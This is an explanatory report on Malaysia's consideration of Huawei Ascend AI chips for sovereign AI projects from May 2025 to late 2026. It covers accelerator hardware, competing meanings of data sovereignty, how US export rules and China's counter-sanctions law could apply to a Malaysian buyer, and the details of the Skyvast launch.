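# Malaysia's Plans for Huawei AI Chips, from the May 2025 Announcement to the September 2026 Evaluation

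## Background: Huawei's AI chips and Malaysia's position between US and Chinese suppliers

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national artificial intelligence system built on chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Her office withdrew the remarks on Huawei a day later. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was seriously evaluating Huawei's hardware for a state-funded programme worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), even though US officials had warned against the chip being considered. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* reprints the Bloomberg report, which relies on unnamed sources.

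### Accelerators, servers and clusters

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, which are mostly multiplications and additions on very large grids of numbers. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other's results, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than a general-purpose processor, which does a few at a time. News reports often call these chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because Nvidia, the US company that leads the market, developed its accelerators from graphics chips. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, whereas inference can start with a handful.

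A server is a computer that holds several accelerators, commonly eight, and ordinary processors and storage. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for them to share one job. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for instance, links 384 accelerators in 48 servers.

Reporters covering Malaysia's plans did not always distinguish AI chips (accelerators) from servers. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* described a first installation of one server with eight Huawei accelerators, and a plan for 3,000 accelerators by 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) gave the plan as 3,000 servers. At eight accelerators per server, that would be 24,000 accelerators, eight times as many as in the Developing Telecoms report.

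Running a large AI model requires fast memory and fast links between chips, as well as processors. The memory holding the model's parameters must supply the processor with data quickly, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. R1, the best-known model of the Chinese startup DeepSeek (whose models also figured in the May 2025 announcement), has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The Huawei chip under evaluation in 2026 carries 128 gigabytes, so R1 needs six of them to load and more to serve many users at once. When a model is spread across several chips, they exchange intermediate results at every step, and slow links between them leave expensive processors idle.

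Software is another large requirement. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA, a set of tools and code libraries that works only with Nvidia's chips. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, and buyers often need engineers to convert and retest programs before they run well on it. The chips also need a data center with enough electricity, cooling and network connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats these as the binding limit on national AI plans and argues that a government that considers only data and software is assuming an unlimited supply of all three.

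### The Ascend line

Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. The Ascend 910B became a mainstay of Chinese AI computing after US export rules cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best chips. The Ascend 910C puts two 910B-type processors into one package, which roughly doubles the computing power of each unit without requiring a more advanced manufacturing process. In September 2025, Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series, which uses high-bandwidth memory that the company designed itself.

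In May 2025, it was not publicly known which of these chips Malaysia would get. The deputy minister's speech mentioned Ascend-powered servers without specifying their class, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, also reprinted from Bloomberg. The same article described the Ascend line as largely confined to China then, so a national deployment in Malaysia would have been Huawei's first abroad. In 2026, Bloomberg's sources named the 910C and said the more advanced 950 remained in limited production. Malaysia was thus considering a chip that already had a successor and still trailed Nvidia's products by a wide margin.

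### Four meanings of control

Both the 2025 project and the 2026 programme were labelled "sovereign AI", which generally means AI computing, data and models kept under a country's own control. How much control is enough is disputed. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines the term as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law while keeping enough operational autonomy, and places countries on a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. For Malaysia, it helps to separate four things that a state may want to control, since a project can secure some without the others.

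Of the four, data location is the easiest to promise and to check, but also the most likely to mislead. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites studies in which judging control by data location overstated actual control, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains.

Whoever operates the system can see what it is doing, change its settings, grant access and switch it off. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* treats this control as the central practical issue. A government may own a data centre and still depend on a foreign company's staff to run it.

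Buyers of AI chips depend on the manufacturer for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. No Malaysian company makes accelerators of this class, so Malaysia must rely on a foreign supplier, though it can choose which one. It may also inherit that supplier's security problems. According to Bloomberg's sources, US officials told their Malaysian counterparts that they worried about Huawei equipment handling intelligence material, including information from foreign governments.

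Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has been most pointed about whose law applies to data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows US authorities to make service providers under US jurisdiction hand over data they control, wherever they store it. When Anwar announced a Sovereign AI Cloud in October 2025, he cited the law as a reason Malaysia could not go on as before, The Star's *RM5.9bil allocated for R&D, development in the AI sector, says PM* (2025) reported.

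The table applies the four questions to three arrangements open to Malaysia.

| Arrangement | Data stored in | Operator | Hardware from | Foreign law that may bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | Malaysia | US company | Mostly the US | CLOUD Act, through the operator; US export rules, through the chips |
| Telekom Malaysia with Nvidia chips | Malaysia | Malaysian company | The US | US export rules, through the chips |
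| Telekom Malaysia with Huawei chips | Malaysia | Malaysian company | China | US export rules, if the US view of Huawei's chips holds |

Bloomberg's sources named Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecommunications company, as key operator of the 2026 programme. The CLOUD Act applies to companies that hold or control data, and a chip manufacturer does not ordinarily do either. Replacing a US cloud company with a Malaysian operator would therefore largely keep data out of US courts, provided that the operator does not itself come under US jurisdiction through business in the United States. Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would add little protection, so the CLOUD Act by itself is a weak reason for Malaysia to prefer Huawei hardware.

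A later official statement fits this reading. In November 2026 the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) said that the cloud and its data would be in Malaysia, under Malaysian law, and would remain in the country's "possession, custody and control", according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026). The phrase closely follows the CLOUD Act's test, which covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control". The MCMC left open where the hardware would come from. Astro Awani's *Malaysia, AS berhasrat jalin kerjasama sokong pembangunan Awan AI Berdaulat Malaysia*, a Malay-language report from the national news agency Bernama, adds that US firms could take part if they followed Malaysian procurement procedures and met technical and security requirements.

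### Who decides in Malaysia

"Malaysia" in a headline about Huawei can mean any of several bodies, and they did not always speak together.

The communications ministry oversees telecommunications and MCMC. In May 2025 it launched the Strategic AI Infrastructure, a project with the local firm Skyvast, and its deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, spoke at the launch. Bernama reported from the October 2025 budget speech that MCMC would develop the Sovereign AI Cloud with an investment of 2 billion ringgit.

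The digital ministry did not get that job, although it sets national AI policy and oversees the National AI Office. MDEC, the government's digital economy agency, listed 18 million ringgit for that office in the same budget, less than a hundredth of MCMC's allocation. The ministry's role is closer to planning and promotion. At a Huawei Cloud conference in 2025, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke about ethics and a forthcoming action plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Malaysia SME's *Huawei to boost Malaysia’s AI skills, innovation, and partnerships across ASEAN*. Gobind also attended a ceremony at which Huawei Malaysia and Skyvast exchanged a memorandum on promoting a sovereign AI cloud with Ascend chips, according to an undated News Hub Asia article, *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*.

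The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) handles trade negotiations and export controls, so it has to respond when a technology project upsets a trading partner, as happened in May 2025. *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* (Kamil, 2025) reported the ministry's clarification that the Skyvast project did not belong to the government, although another ministry had launched it earlier that week.

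The Prime Minister's Office stands above these and also heads the National Security Council. Anwar is both prime minister and finance minister, and he introduced the budget in both capacities in *Fourth MADANI Budget 2026* (2025). By September 2026 the security council was dealing with the Huawei question, and Bloomberg's sources said its officials would travel to Washington that month to discuss it. The security side of the government already had its own dealings with Huawei. In July 2026 the National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum of understanding with Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary, in Anwar's presence, to cover joint research, training and sharing threat intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026).

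### American data centres, Chinese networks

Before May 2025 US and Chinese companies had each built a strong position in Malaysia, in largely different parts of the market.

US firms led in data centres. Microsoft had pledged $2.2 billion, partly for its West Malaysia cloud region, a group of data centres, and Google had pledged $2 billion for a data centre and cloud region in the state of Selangor. Newswav's *Budget 2026* gives both figures. US rules of the time barred large US cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their worldwide capacity in a country such as Malaysia, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Oracle's planned clusters would have exceeded that limit.

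Totals for the whole industry are larger, but they run past May 2025 and include investors from other countries. Ganglani's *SoftBank weighs a $50 billion AI bet on Malaysia* (2026) puts recorded data centre investment at $94 billion from 2021 to the middle of 2026, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) gives nearly $100 billion since 2021. Neither total measures how much is in operation. The Business Times counted 55 data centres in operation out of 117 projects that Malaysia had approved by November 2026.

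Huawei's business was in telephone networks and in the cloud services of Malaysian companies, and is harder to value in dollars. The Swedish supplier Ericsson had won the contract for Malaysia's first 5G network. In November 2024 the government chose U Mobile, the country's smallest mobile operator, to build a second one. U Mobile signed memoranda with Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE for the work, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia’s U Mobile signs MoU’s with Huawei and ZTE*. Telekom Malaysia uses Huawei technology in its cloud infrastructure, but its AI computing service still ran on Nvidia chips in September 2026, which shows that Huawei's strength in networks had not given it a place in AI hardware. Huawei told Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Huawei kept investing in goodwill,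 and later in 2025 Huawei Cloud promised to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI skills and develop 200 local partners within three years.

This division of the market helps explain why Huawei's opening came with a "sovereign" project. US cloud companies building in Malaysia were never likely to buy Ascend chips. A Malaysian company running a system for the Malaysian state was a more likely customer, especially if it already used Huawei's cloud technology. But the Malaysian government also wanted US investment and a steady supply of Nvidia chips, and the US government could make both harder to get.

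### Chronology

- **13 May 2025:** The US Commerce Department warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips may violate US export controls.
- **19 May 2025:** Teo Nie Ching announces a national AI system with Huawei hardware at the launch of the Strategic AI Infrastructure.
- **20–21 May 2025:** Teo's office withdraws the remarks on Huawei, and MITI says that the government is not involved in the project.
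- **10 October 2025:** Anwar announces the 2 billion ringgit Sovereign AI Cloud in the budget for 2026.
- **26 October 2025:** Malaysia and the US sign the pact described in USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.
- **7 September 2026:** Bloomberg reports that Malaysia is seriously evaluating the Ascend 910C for its sovereign AI programme.
- **18 November 2026:** Anwar and President Donald Trump announce US cooperation on the cloud, with an offer of $50 million, as Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026) reports.

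## The US warning: how American export rules could reach Huawei chips used in Malaysia

On 13 May 2025, six days before the Malaysian launch, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, warned companies worldwide that using certain Chinese AI chips could break US law. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D accelerators as examples. The guidance applies to any chip of the same class from a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so it presumably covers the newer Ascend 950 too.

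BIS argues that Huawei and its manufacturers probably broke US rules when they made the chips, and that anyone who knows this and later handles one commits a further violation. On this reasoning, the rules can apply to a sale to Malaysia even though Huawei isn't American and the sale need not involve the United States.

### From a Chinese factory to a foreign buyer

US regulations put the most powerful AI chips in category 3A090. One way a chip can qualify is by having a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 12,800.

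BIS then has to bring a chip made abroad under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of commercial technology. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends those regulations to some foreign goods made with US technology. Under the version in force in April 2026, a 3A090 chip is covered if it is the direct product of listed software or technology that is itself under US control. It is also covered if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of listed US-origin software or technology. The November 2024 version of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A chip can therefore be covered because one essential machine in the plant is a direct product of that US software or technology, even if a company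 outside the United States built the machine.

The two versions differ in which destinations they cover. In 2024 the rule covered chips bound for listed countries, including China, or for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. By April 2026 it covered chips bound for anywhere in the world. The change makes little difference to the case against Ascend chips, because the transactions BIS objects to took place while Huawei was having the chips made, and both versions cover deliveries to a Chinese company.

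Huawei is also on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Its entry is marked "Footnote 1", which triggers a separate version of the foreign direct product rule. That version covers foreign-made items, whatever their performance, when a company with this mark is a party to the transaction.

For a chip subject to US export rules, a violation occurs only if someone took a step that needed a licence without having one. BIS points to three such steps: the transfer of design files from the Chinese designer to the factory, the delivery of finished chips from the factory back to the designer or seller, and the involvement of a marked Entity List company. It does not identify a factory, a shipment or a date. The whole warning depends on its presumption that there is a "high probability" that these steps needed a licence and that, unless someone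 obtained one, the chips' design or production probably broke the rules.

The last rule in the chain is General Prohibition 10. BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* bars anyone from dealing in or using an item subject to the regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Much like a law against handling stolen goods, the prohibition can apply to a buyer who had no part in the original violation.

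*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred. BIS used the same phrase in its notice, so a company that has read the notice will struggle to say that it did not know. Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, traces this use of public notices to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Until then, General Prohibition 10 had mostly come up when a company reported its own illegal export and had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission. In March 2022, BIS began publishing lists of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of US rules. Anyone who then refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft could hardly claim not to know about the violation. The May 2025 notice does the same for a class of chips.

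### Acts covered and ways out

General Prohibition 10 covers selling, transferring, exporting, financing, ordering, buying, storing, using, lending, transporting and servicing. A related provision in BIS's *Part 764* adds negotiating to facilitate such acts. On a literal reading, a company that discusses terms for Ascend servers could be in violation before buying any.

According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have gone further in meetings with industry, saying that a company would risk enforcement by supplying a part that someone else builds into a server containing a covered chip. They also said that software updates supporting the chip count as servicing it. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear. The objection seems good, because the prohibition concerns dealings with the item involved in the violation, and a firm that sells a power supply or a cable has not obviously dealt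 with the Huawei chip.

BIS allows few exceptions. It says it will not act against someone who obtains a covered chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. A Malaysian laboratory could probably take a 910C apart under this exception, but it would be hard to justify a pilot cluster that did work for ministries, even if the government called it an evaluation.

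A buyer can also ask its supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the delivery of the chip from it. If the supplier confirms both, the presumption no longer applies. The regulations allow no licence exceptions (standing permissions to export without an individual application) to General Prohibition 10. The law firm Crowell notes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that a company would need a separate waiver.

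### Penalties

A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil fine for each violation at $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

A company in Kuala Lumpur would probably worry less about prison and fines than about a denial order, which cuts a named party off from goods subject to US rules. General Prohibition 4 forbids everyone else to violate an order that BIS has issued, so suppliers in other countries would also have to stop dealing in those goods with the company. A denial order could stop Telekom Malaysia from replacing or adding to the Nvidia chips in its existing AI service. It could also affect the US software and network equipment that any large telecommunications company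 uses.

### A Malaysian operator in the chain

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 100 servers from Huawei, each with eight 910Cs, and installs them in its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur. It orders, buys, stores and uses 800 chips of a model that BIS has named, and these acts clearly fall under the prohibition.

The company could argue that the prohibition does not bind it. *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, at one point describes General Prohibition 10 as a restriction on "US persons", which would exclude a Malaysian company. The regulation has no such limit. General Prohibition 7 is expressly confined to certain activities of US persons, so BIS knew how to write such a restriction. Crowell also reads the notice as covering non-US persons, and BIS addressed it to companies "in the United States and abroad". Malaysia may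 still object that the United States has no right to regulate a purchase between a Chinese seller and a Malaysian buyer, but that objection would carry more weight in diplomacy than before a US court.

The company has a better argument about the original violation. BIS guidance does not itself have the force of law, and a court need not accept a presumption just because BIS has published it. If BIS brought a case, it would have to connect these 800 chips to US technology and to a transfer that needed a licence. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove those connections beyond reasonable doubt, and also prove that the company acted wilfully.

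But Huawei and its manufacturers hold the evidence that could clear the chips. To show that no US technology was involved, the company would need to know which design software Huawei used and which machines the factory used, including the testing equipment. Huawei has little reason to give a customer that information, especially for use in a dispute with the US government. BIS has the advantage on licences because it knows which ones it has granted. Lichtenbaum concludes that a company unable to show that BIS authorised a chip's production may be found liable.

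The company would have a weak case that it lacked knowledge. It could argue that BIS had notified it only of a suspicion, and that an accusation against a whole class of products is not knowledge about any one of them. A written assurance from Huawei would help this defence if the company had reason to believe it. But by September 2026 US officials had raised Huawei directly with Malaysia, so a state-linked operator could hardly claim to have missed the warning.

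The company might lose its suppliers even if it won in court. A bank asked to finance the servers, or a US software company asked to support them, would face the same prohibition and earn much less from the project, so many would refuse without waiting for a judge to decide whether BIS's reading is right. The aircraft lists worked this way, because an airliner cannot fly abroad for long if nobody there will service it. An AI data centre is less exposed because Huawei supplies much of the hardware and software itself, but the centre still needs financing, ordinary servers and programs from other companies.

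### If the buyer is a government

The regulations prohibit violations by any "person", a term they define to include governments and government agencies. On paper, a Malaysian ministry that bought Ascend chips would therefore be subject to the same prohibitions as a company.

In practice it would be much harder to punish. Foreign states have broad immunity in US courts, though there is an exception for commercial activity and state-owned companies have weaker protection. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the main US statute on foreign immunity does not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal prosecution. BIS could in principle issue a denial order against a ministry, but that would be a diplomatic rupture as well as a legal penalty.

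Washington would more likely put pressure on Malaysia through trade. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists measures for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule: import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower standing in the export control system. BIS did not write these measures for governments that buy Huawei chips, but they suggest what Washington might use against one.

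State ownership of the programme therefore gives Malaysia only limited protection. If Telekom Malaysia operates the system, a company with US suppliers will be using the chips, and BIS can act against a company far more easily than against a ministry.

### The words BIS removed

BIS announced the guidance in a press release, which it soon reworded. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported on 13 May that, in the original wording, using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. The later version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but refers only to alerting industry to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The Japan Times reported the change the following week.

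The edit made the announcement more accurate, because the original sentence allowed no exceptions. General Prohibition 10 applies only if there is a violation and the user knows about it, so using an Ascend chip cannot be illegal in every case. BIS might have authorised the chip's production, or someone renting a computer might not know which chip it contains.

BIS did not narrow the law when it rewrote the press release, because a press release creates no legal duties and the regulation itself was not amended. The guidance still names the 910C, presumes a violation and addresses companies outside the United States, so the missing phrase did not reduce the legal risk for a Malaysian buyer.

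### China's counter-threat

The warning came days after the United States and China had agreed a truce in their trade war at talks in Geneva. AP's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025) reported that China had objected publicly by 15 May while continuing to lift its own retaliatory measures. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) then reported that Beijing had also objected strongly through official channels. MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025) summarised a statement in which China's commerce ministry said that the revised wording had left the measure's "discriminatory nature" unchanged.

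On 21 May the ministry invoked China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and, according to Freshfields, warned that people and organisations who implement the US measure, or help to implement it, could face legal consequences in China. The 2021 law allows Chinese companies to sue in Chinese courts those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

BIS may act against a Malaysian company that buys the chips, but if the company cancels an order and cites the US guidance, Huawei may have grounds to sue it in China. A company that demands proof of US authorisation from Huawei, as BIS recommends, could also be accused of helping to enforce the US measure.

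The Chinese threat is easier to avoid. Buying 910Cs leaves evidence in invoices and hardware, whereas a company that chooses Nvidia can cite price, performance or software and never mention the guidance. The risk also depends on how much business the company does in China, because a Chinese judgment is hard to enforce against a firm with nothing there. A person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration told Bloomberg, according to Deccan Chronicle, that the government regards any decision on the matter as purely commercial. That description would help under the Chinese law, which is aimed at those who carry out US policy, but it would be no defence under General Prohibition 10, where the buyer's motive is irrelevant.

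### Status and enforcement in late 2026

The guidance was very probably still in force in late 2026, although no recent BIS statement settled the matter. The text was on BIS's website in November 2025, and Deccan Chronicle's Bloomberg report in September 2026 treated the warning about the 910C as current US policy. A State Department spokesperson quoted in the report warned against "untrusted suppliers" without naming Huawei, and gave no sign that US policy had changed.

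The Huawei warning is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on AI chip exports that a November 2026 rule formally rescinded. The two could be confused because BIS first announced the rescission in the same press release as the warning. The warning is based on General Prohibition 10 and the foreign direct product rule, which both predate the AI Diffusion Rule. The summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention the Huawei guidance.

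The new rule may even have strengthened BIS's case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence, from 19 November 2026, for advanced computing items sent to or within Malaysia, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies. BIS's stated reason was the risk of diversion, but if the 910C is subject to US rules, as BIS maintains, a shipment of 910Cs from China to Telekom Malaysia would seem to need a licence too. BIS could then treat an unlicensed delivery as a violation without having to reconstruct what happened between Huawei and its factory, though it would still have to show that the chips came from US technology.

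BIS is not publicly known to have punished any foreign user of Ascend chips under the guidance. The Bloomberg report, published sixteen months after the warning, mentions no such case. BIS does not publish every inquiry or private warning, so it may have acted without outsiders knowing. It has had few obvious targets outside China, since Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. According to Bloomberg's sources, some US officials took Malaysia's retreat in May 2025 as evidence that the policy worked as a deterrent. No court is known to have ruled on whether BIS could penalise a foreign buyer that went ahead.

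## The May 2025 announcement: what was promised and what existed

On 19 May 2025, six days after the US warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched the Strategic AI Infrastructure with a speech and a press conference. A local outlet, Malaysia-China Insight, first reported the launch, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt backpedals on Huawei AI rollout amid US-China tensions*. Teo called the launch "a national declaration", but the only AI hardware reported to be running was one server with eight accelerators.

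The rest was at an earlier stage. The Malaysian firm Skyvast and its Chinese partner Leadyo planned to install 3,000 accelerators by 2026. Teo also described an off-grid data centre in the northern state of Perlis as the largest of its kind in the region, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025). Skyvast's chief executive, Lim Chee Siong, expected the technology park there to be ready within two years, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Launches Region’s First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025).

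Teo's speech named Huawei. Bloomberg's reporters saw her prepared remarks, and Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025) quotes her claim that Malaysia would be first to activate "Ascend GPU-powered AI servers at national scale". A copy of The Vibes' article on the news site Newswav includes a similar sentence that is missing from The Vibes' own page. Bernama's article, time-stamped the following afternoon, does not mention Huawei either. But Yong's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* summarised Bernama's coverage before Teo's office withdrew the remarks, and that summary names Huawei's Ascend, so the name was probably edited out later.

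### Skyvast and its partners

Skyvast is a private company with no government ownership, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. It builds and runs data centres and sells computing services from them. On launch day, VSTECS, a listed Malaysian technology distributor, announced that it would market these services nationwide to companies and public institutions (VSTECS, 2025). Customers could rent accelerators ("GPU-as-a-service") or pay to use AI tools running on them ("AI-as-a-service").

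On 10 April, Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary had exchanged its memorandum on a sovereign AI cloud with Skyvast Cloud, one of several companies using the Skyvast name. The memorandum covered Huawei's Ascend accelerators, Kunpeng servers, cloud software and network equipment. TechNode Global reported that Huawei described the project as Ascend's first deployment outside the Chinese market. Sam Majid, head of Malaysia's National AI Office, welcomed the cooperation in the Malaysian government's *Malaysia-China Groups Synergise To Advance Digital Technologies* (2025). Such a memorandum usually records an intention to work together, without obliging anyone to buy anything.

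Skyvast and Leadyo, a chip-testing company, jointly presented the plan for 3,000 accelerators. Leadyo's chief executive, Zhang Yifeng, told reporters that the company had chosen Malaysia for its good relations with China, its semiconductor industry and its skilled workers.

CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* put the cost at $160 million, with $100 million for the cloud and a data link with Shanghai, and $60 million for accelerators. It described a consortium led by Skyvast, with Huawei and Leadyo as partners, but did not say what each contributed. The launch coverage does not indicate that the Malaysian government paid for any of the project.

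The government appeared as a customer. The consortium planned to divide the accelerators equally between the public and private sectors, and Bernama listed the Prime Minister's Office and Teo's own ministry, communications, among the early users. The project was privately owned and, as far as anyone reported, privately funded, as the trade ministry (MITI) insisted two days later, but Teo had called it "a strategic national asset".

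### The server and the model

The communications ministry identified the machine as an AlterMatic DT250 with eight Ascend accelerators, run by Skyvast Cloud. Bernama reported that it offered 20% higher performance and 30% energy savings compared with "industry peers". These figures mean little without a named competing product or test.

The server's ownership is less clear. Huawei said afterwards that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, which seems to conflict with the ministry's description. Both could be true if Leadyo or another company bought the chips in China, or if Huawei lent them for a demonstration. The server's brand name slightly supports an indirect route, since Huawei sells its own eight-processor machine as the *Atlas 800 Training Server*. But no published invoice or shipping record settles the question, and the ministry may have been wrong about the chips.

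Eight accelerators are enough for a trial or a small group of offices. RinggitPlus' *SNS Network And NVIDIA Unveil Malaysia's First AI Cloud Infrastructure* describes a service from the Malaysian company SNS Network that had 64 Nvidia chips, eight times as many, in eight servers at a Telekom Malaysia data centre. Skyvast's equipment was therefore not "national scale", though the term fairly described its intended market.

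The server hosted a large language model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of models such as R1, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Malaysia therefore didn't need a supply agreement, although Bloomberg's paraphrase of Teo's remarks, that DeepSeek was making one of its models available to Malaysia, suggests one. A week before the launch, the Asia School of Business (2025), in Kuala Lumpur, had called this openness important for Malaysia. US cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, had offered R1 since January 2025, so the claim of a first deployment outside China is true only if it is limited to national deployments.

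The launch coverage did not specify which DeepSeek model Skyvast used, a detail that would help identify the chips. Eight Ascend 910Cs could hold the full R1. Eight of the older 910Bs, at 64 gigabytes each, have only 512 gigabytes in total, so on those chips Skyvast would have had to compress the model further or use a smaller one.

### Three thousand chips or three thousand servers

Bloomberg described the promised expansion as "3,000 units of Huawei's primary AI offering". This was Bloomberg's paraphrase, but Free Malaysia Today mistakenly printed it as Teo's own words. The phrase could mean chips or servers. In Bloomberg's article, it came directly after Teo's quoted remark about "AI servers", and Malay Mail (2025), citing Bloomberg, then reported 3,000 servers.

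The Vibes, which covered the speech on the day, reported 3,000 chips. Bernama reported 3,000 "advanced GPUs" and attributed the plan to Skyvast and Leadyo. TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region’s First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei’s Ascend* takes its figure of eight Ascend chips from an article on the launch in The Edge, a Malaysian business newspaper, and its figure of 3,000 GPUs from Developing Telecoms.

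The table compares the two readings, assuming eight accelerators per server. The last column shows CRN Asia's $60 million accelerator budget divided by the number of chips.

| Reading | Accelerators | Servers | Compared with the eight running | Budget per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as running in May 2025 | 8 | 1 | – | – |
| 3,000 chips by 2026 | 3,000 | 375 | 375 times as many | $20,000 |
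| 3,000 servers by 2026 | 24,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 times as many | $2,500 |

The budget strongly suggests that the figure of 3,000 refers to chips rather than servers. $20,000 is a plausible price for a data centre accelerator, whereas $2,500 is closer to the price of a high-end gaming graphics card. CRN Asia also described the rollout in GPUs, starting with 500 and reaching 3,000 by the end of 2026, although its dates for the earlier stages contradict each other. The figure of 3,000 servers is most likely a misreading of Bloomberg's ambiguous phrase.

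Even 3,000 chips would have been a modest installation by the standards of Malaysia's data centres. The news site Domino Theory compared the plan with Oracle's proposed Malaysian investment, which included a cluster able to hold up to 131,000 Nvidia chips, about 44 times as many as Skyvast's full plan. Skyvast's 3,000 chips would still have provided a real computing service, while the single server was closer to a demonstration.

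### An unspecified Ascend

Neither Teo's speech, as Bloomberg reported it, nor the April memorandum specified the model of Ascend chip. Chee (2025) noted at the time, in *Malaysia Launches First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure In The Region*, that the eight GPUs were identified only as "high-end".

When Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Malaysia was evaluating the Ascend 910C, TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (2026) added that "the same chip is back on the table", but gave no evidence that the 2025 project used the 910C. The project may have used either that chip or the less powerful 910B. A model number from the DT250 or an order for the planned chips would show which. Without one, it is safe to say only that the 2025 project and the 2026 evaluation both involved Huawei's Ascend line.

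### The speech's case for sovereignty

Teo argued that Malaysia had the talent and ambition for AI but depended on foreign infrastructure and had limited access to powerful computers. She warned that if it did not act, it would rely on "infrastructure governed by others, under laws written by others". As a remedy, she said at the press conference, Malaysians would store the data in Malaysia, manage the system and develop the AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). In September 2026 she told an industry conference that the country must do more than consume technology, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Must Move Beyond Consumer AI, Scale Home-grown Solutions For ASEAN* (2026).

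How well the project addressed her complaint depends on whether the control in question is over where data is stored, who operates the system, who supplies it or which country's law applies.

The announced system did fairly well on data location. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to China, but a copy of the model on a Malaysian server can answer them without contacting DeepSeek. SNS Network's Nvidia machines could do the same, so this benefit did not depend on Huawei.

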